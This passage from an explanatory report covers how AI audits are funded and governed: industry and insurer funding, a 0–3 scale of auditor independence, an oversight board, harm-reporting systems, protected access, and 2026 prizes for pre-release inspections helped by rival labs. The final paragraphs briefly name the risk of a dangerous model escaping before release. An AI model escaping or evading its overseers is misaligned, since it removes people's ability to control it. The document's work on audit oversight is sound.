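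Boiler owners wanted to know whether their own boilers were about to explode. A company that sells hiring software has less to lose if its product treats women unfairly, so such companies are less likely to set up a voluntary fund. Companies that pay for a fund may also try to steer it towards questions they are comfortable with. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* proposes limiting this influence by letting industry pay for shared testing tools, while only outside money would fund the work of deciding what counts as safe.

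The fund's rules would determine who could afford to audit. A contribution of $10 million would pay for ten audits of AI companies at $1 million each, or for the wages for more than 600 hiring-tool tests at the $15,600 estimated earlier. If the fund accepted proposals from outsiders, a union or a local newsroom could choose a system and test it without a contract with its owner. If the fund paid only for assessments of the contributing companies' models, most of the money would go to specialists such as METR and Apollo Research.

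*Frontier AI Auditing* also suggests that insurers could pay. An insurer that covers an AI company's losses wants an accurate estimate of the risk, whereas the company may prefer a flattering one. But insurers care about harms that lead to claims. If rejected applicants never learn that a tool discriminated against them, they won't sue, and the insurer has little reason to pay for a bias audit. Two contributors to the paper worked at the AI Underwriting Company, an insurance start-up that could benefit if insurers took on this role.

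### Grading an auditor's independence

In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) grade who controls the auditor on a scale from 0 to 3, instead of simply calling the auditor independent or not. They designed the scale for audits of AI agents, but it also fits other audits.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The people who run the system review it themselves | Engineers test their own model |
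| 1 | Another team in the same organisation and reporting line | An employer's in-house team audits its hiring tool |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the auditee hires and pays | ORCAA audits HireVue |
| 3 | Someone other than the auditee appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable access | A regulator sends its own inspector |

They place most of today's third-party algorithmic audits at grade 2, counting paid contractors as third parties. They suggest at least grade 1 for low-risk systems, grade 2 for high-risk ones and grade 3 where safety is critical. Their model assumes that an auditor who could report a fault does so 60% of the time at grade 1, 90% at grade 2 and always at grade 3. Evidence from other industries suggests that 90% may be too high for an auditor who depends on the client for more work.

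Some important auditors don't fit the scale. METR takes no fee from Anthropic, which would put it above grade 2, but Anthropic decides whether to admit it and can end its access, so it falls short of grade 3. ProPublica chose to investigate COMPAS itself and took no money from Northpointe, but had no enforceable right to see the formula. Grade 3 combines appointment, payment and access. Reporting each one separately would be more informative because it would show which ones an auditor lacks.

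### An oversight board, incident reports and protected access

Raji and colleagues propose taking these powers away from the company. An oversight board, inside a public agency or separate from it, would set standards and monitor auditors. It could require rotation, punish misconduct and ban auditors from selling other services to their clients. A regulator or accreditation body would choose the auditor, or a central fund would pay the auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing* also calls for an "auditor of auditors". Both papers model this oversight on the board that Congress created after Enron to oversee the auditors of public companies. According to one study that Raji and colleagues cite, the board's inspections drove lower-quality auditors out of the market.

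Accreditation could also drive out good auditors who lack money or formal qualifications. Raji and colleagues want accreditation to be open to journalists, law firms and public-interest groups as well as academics. They prefer accreditation by a professional body to government licences, because licences tend to reduce the supply of services without clearly improving quality. Journalists would still need to be free to investigate without accreditation, since a board that could revoke their status could also pressure them.

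The second part of the plan is a national system for reporting harm from algorithms. Regulators could use the reports to decide what to audit, and could hire outsiders or offer bounties for work on systems that attract repeated complaints. Complaints about nursing homes predicted how the homes did at later inspections, so such reports can be informative. But people in low-income and minority neighbourhoods complain less about problems such as damaged streets, and job applicants can't report software they don't know about. Regulators would need to look for harms in places with few complaints, and to require employers to disclose the tools they use.

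Approved auditors would also get protected access to confidential systems. NIST's facial recognition tests show that this can work, because companies let NIST run their models through a special interface without handing over the models. An auditor who misused the access, for instance by selling information to a competitor, could lose accreditation. These rules would address companies' concerns about trade secrets better than letting each company write its own terms.

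Raji and colleagues drew their evidence selectively from fields as different as accounting and restaurant inspection, and they acknowledge that the reforms may work only in combination. Even a well-paid auditor can't find much without access, and an auditor with full access may keep quiet about problems if the company decides whether to hire them again.

### Progress by the end of 2026

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, called for progress by the end of the year towards alternatives to auditors being paid by the companies they audit. It didn't recommend a particular model or define what would count as progress. By early December, more detailed proposals had appeared and donors had given METR far more money. But no public or industry fund seems to have started paying for AI audits regularly, and the main agreement of the autumn leaves each company to hire its own auditor,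 so the aim has been met only if proposals and donations count as progress.

Who pays the auditor may soon matter more, because California and dozens of countries want compulsory AI audits, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Requiring audits without a rule about who chooses the auditor would mostly bring more business to auditors that companies like.

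In 2026 the philanthropic organisation SFC announced prizes worth $5 million to $20 million, the closest thing to pooled funding announced that year. 杨 (2026), in *公益组织SFC设立ISPA前沿AI实验室互审奖金*, reports that the investor Jaan Tallinn will provide at least $5 million. He will also add $1 for every $2 from other donors, up to another $5 million, so the prizes will reach $20 million only if other donors give $10 million.

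The prizes are for inspections led by an independent organisation, with extra experts and computing power from a rival AI company. A rival has the skill to find faults and a reason to care if a dangerous model escapes, but it could learn its competitor's secrets. The inspected company must agree to take part, and Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic, so the prizes don't remove every conflict of interest. They also cover only dangers that arise before a model's release, such as theft or escape, so they would not help a reporter test a bank's lending model.
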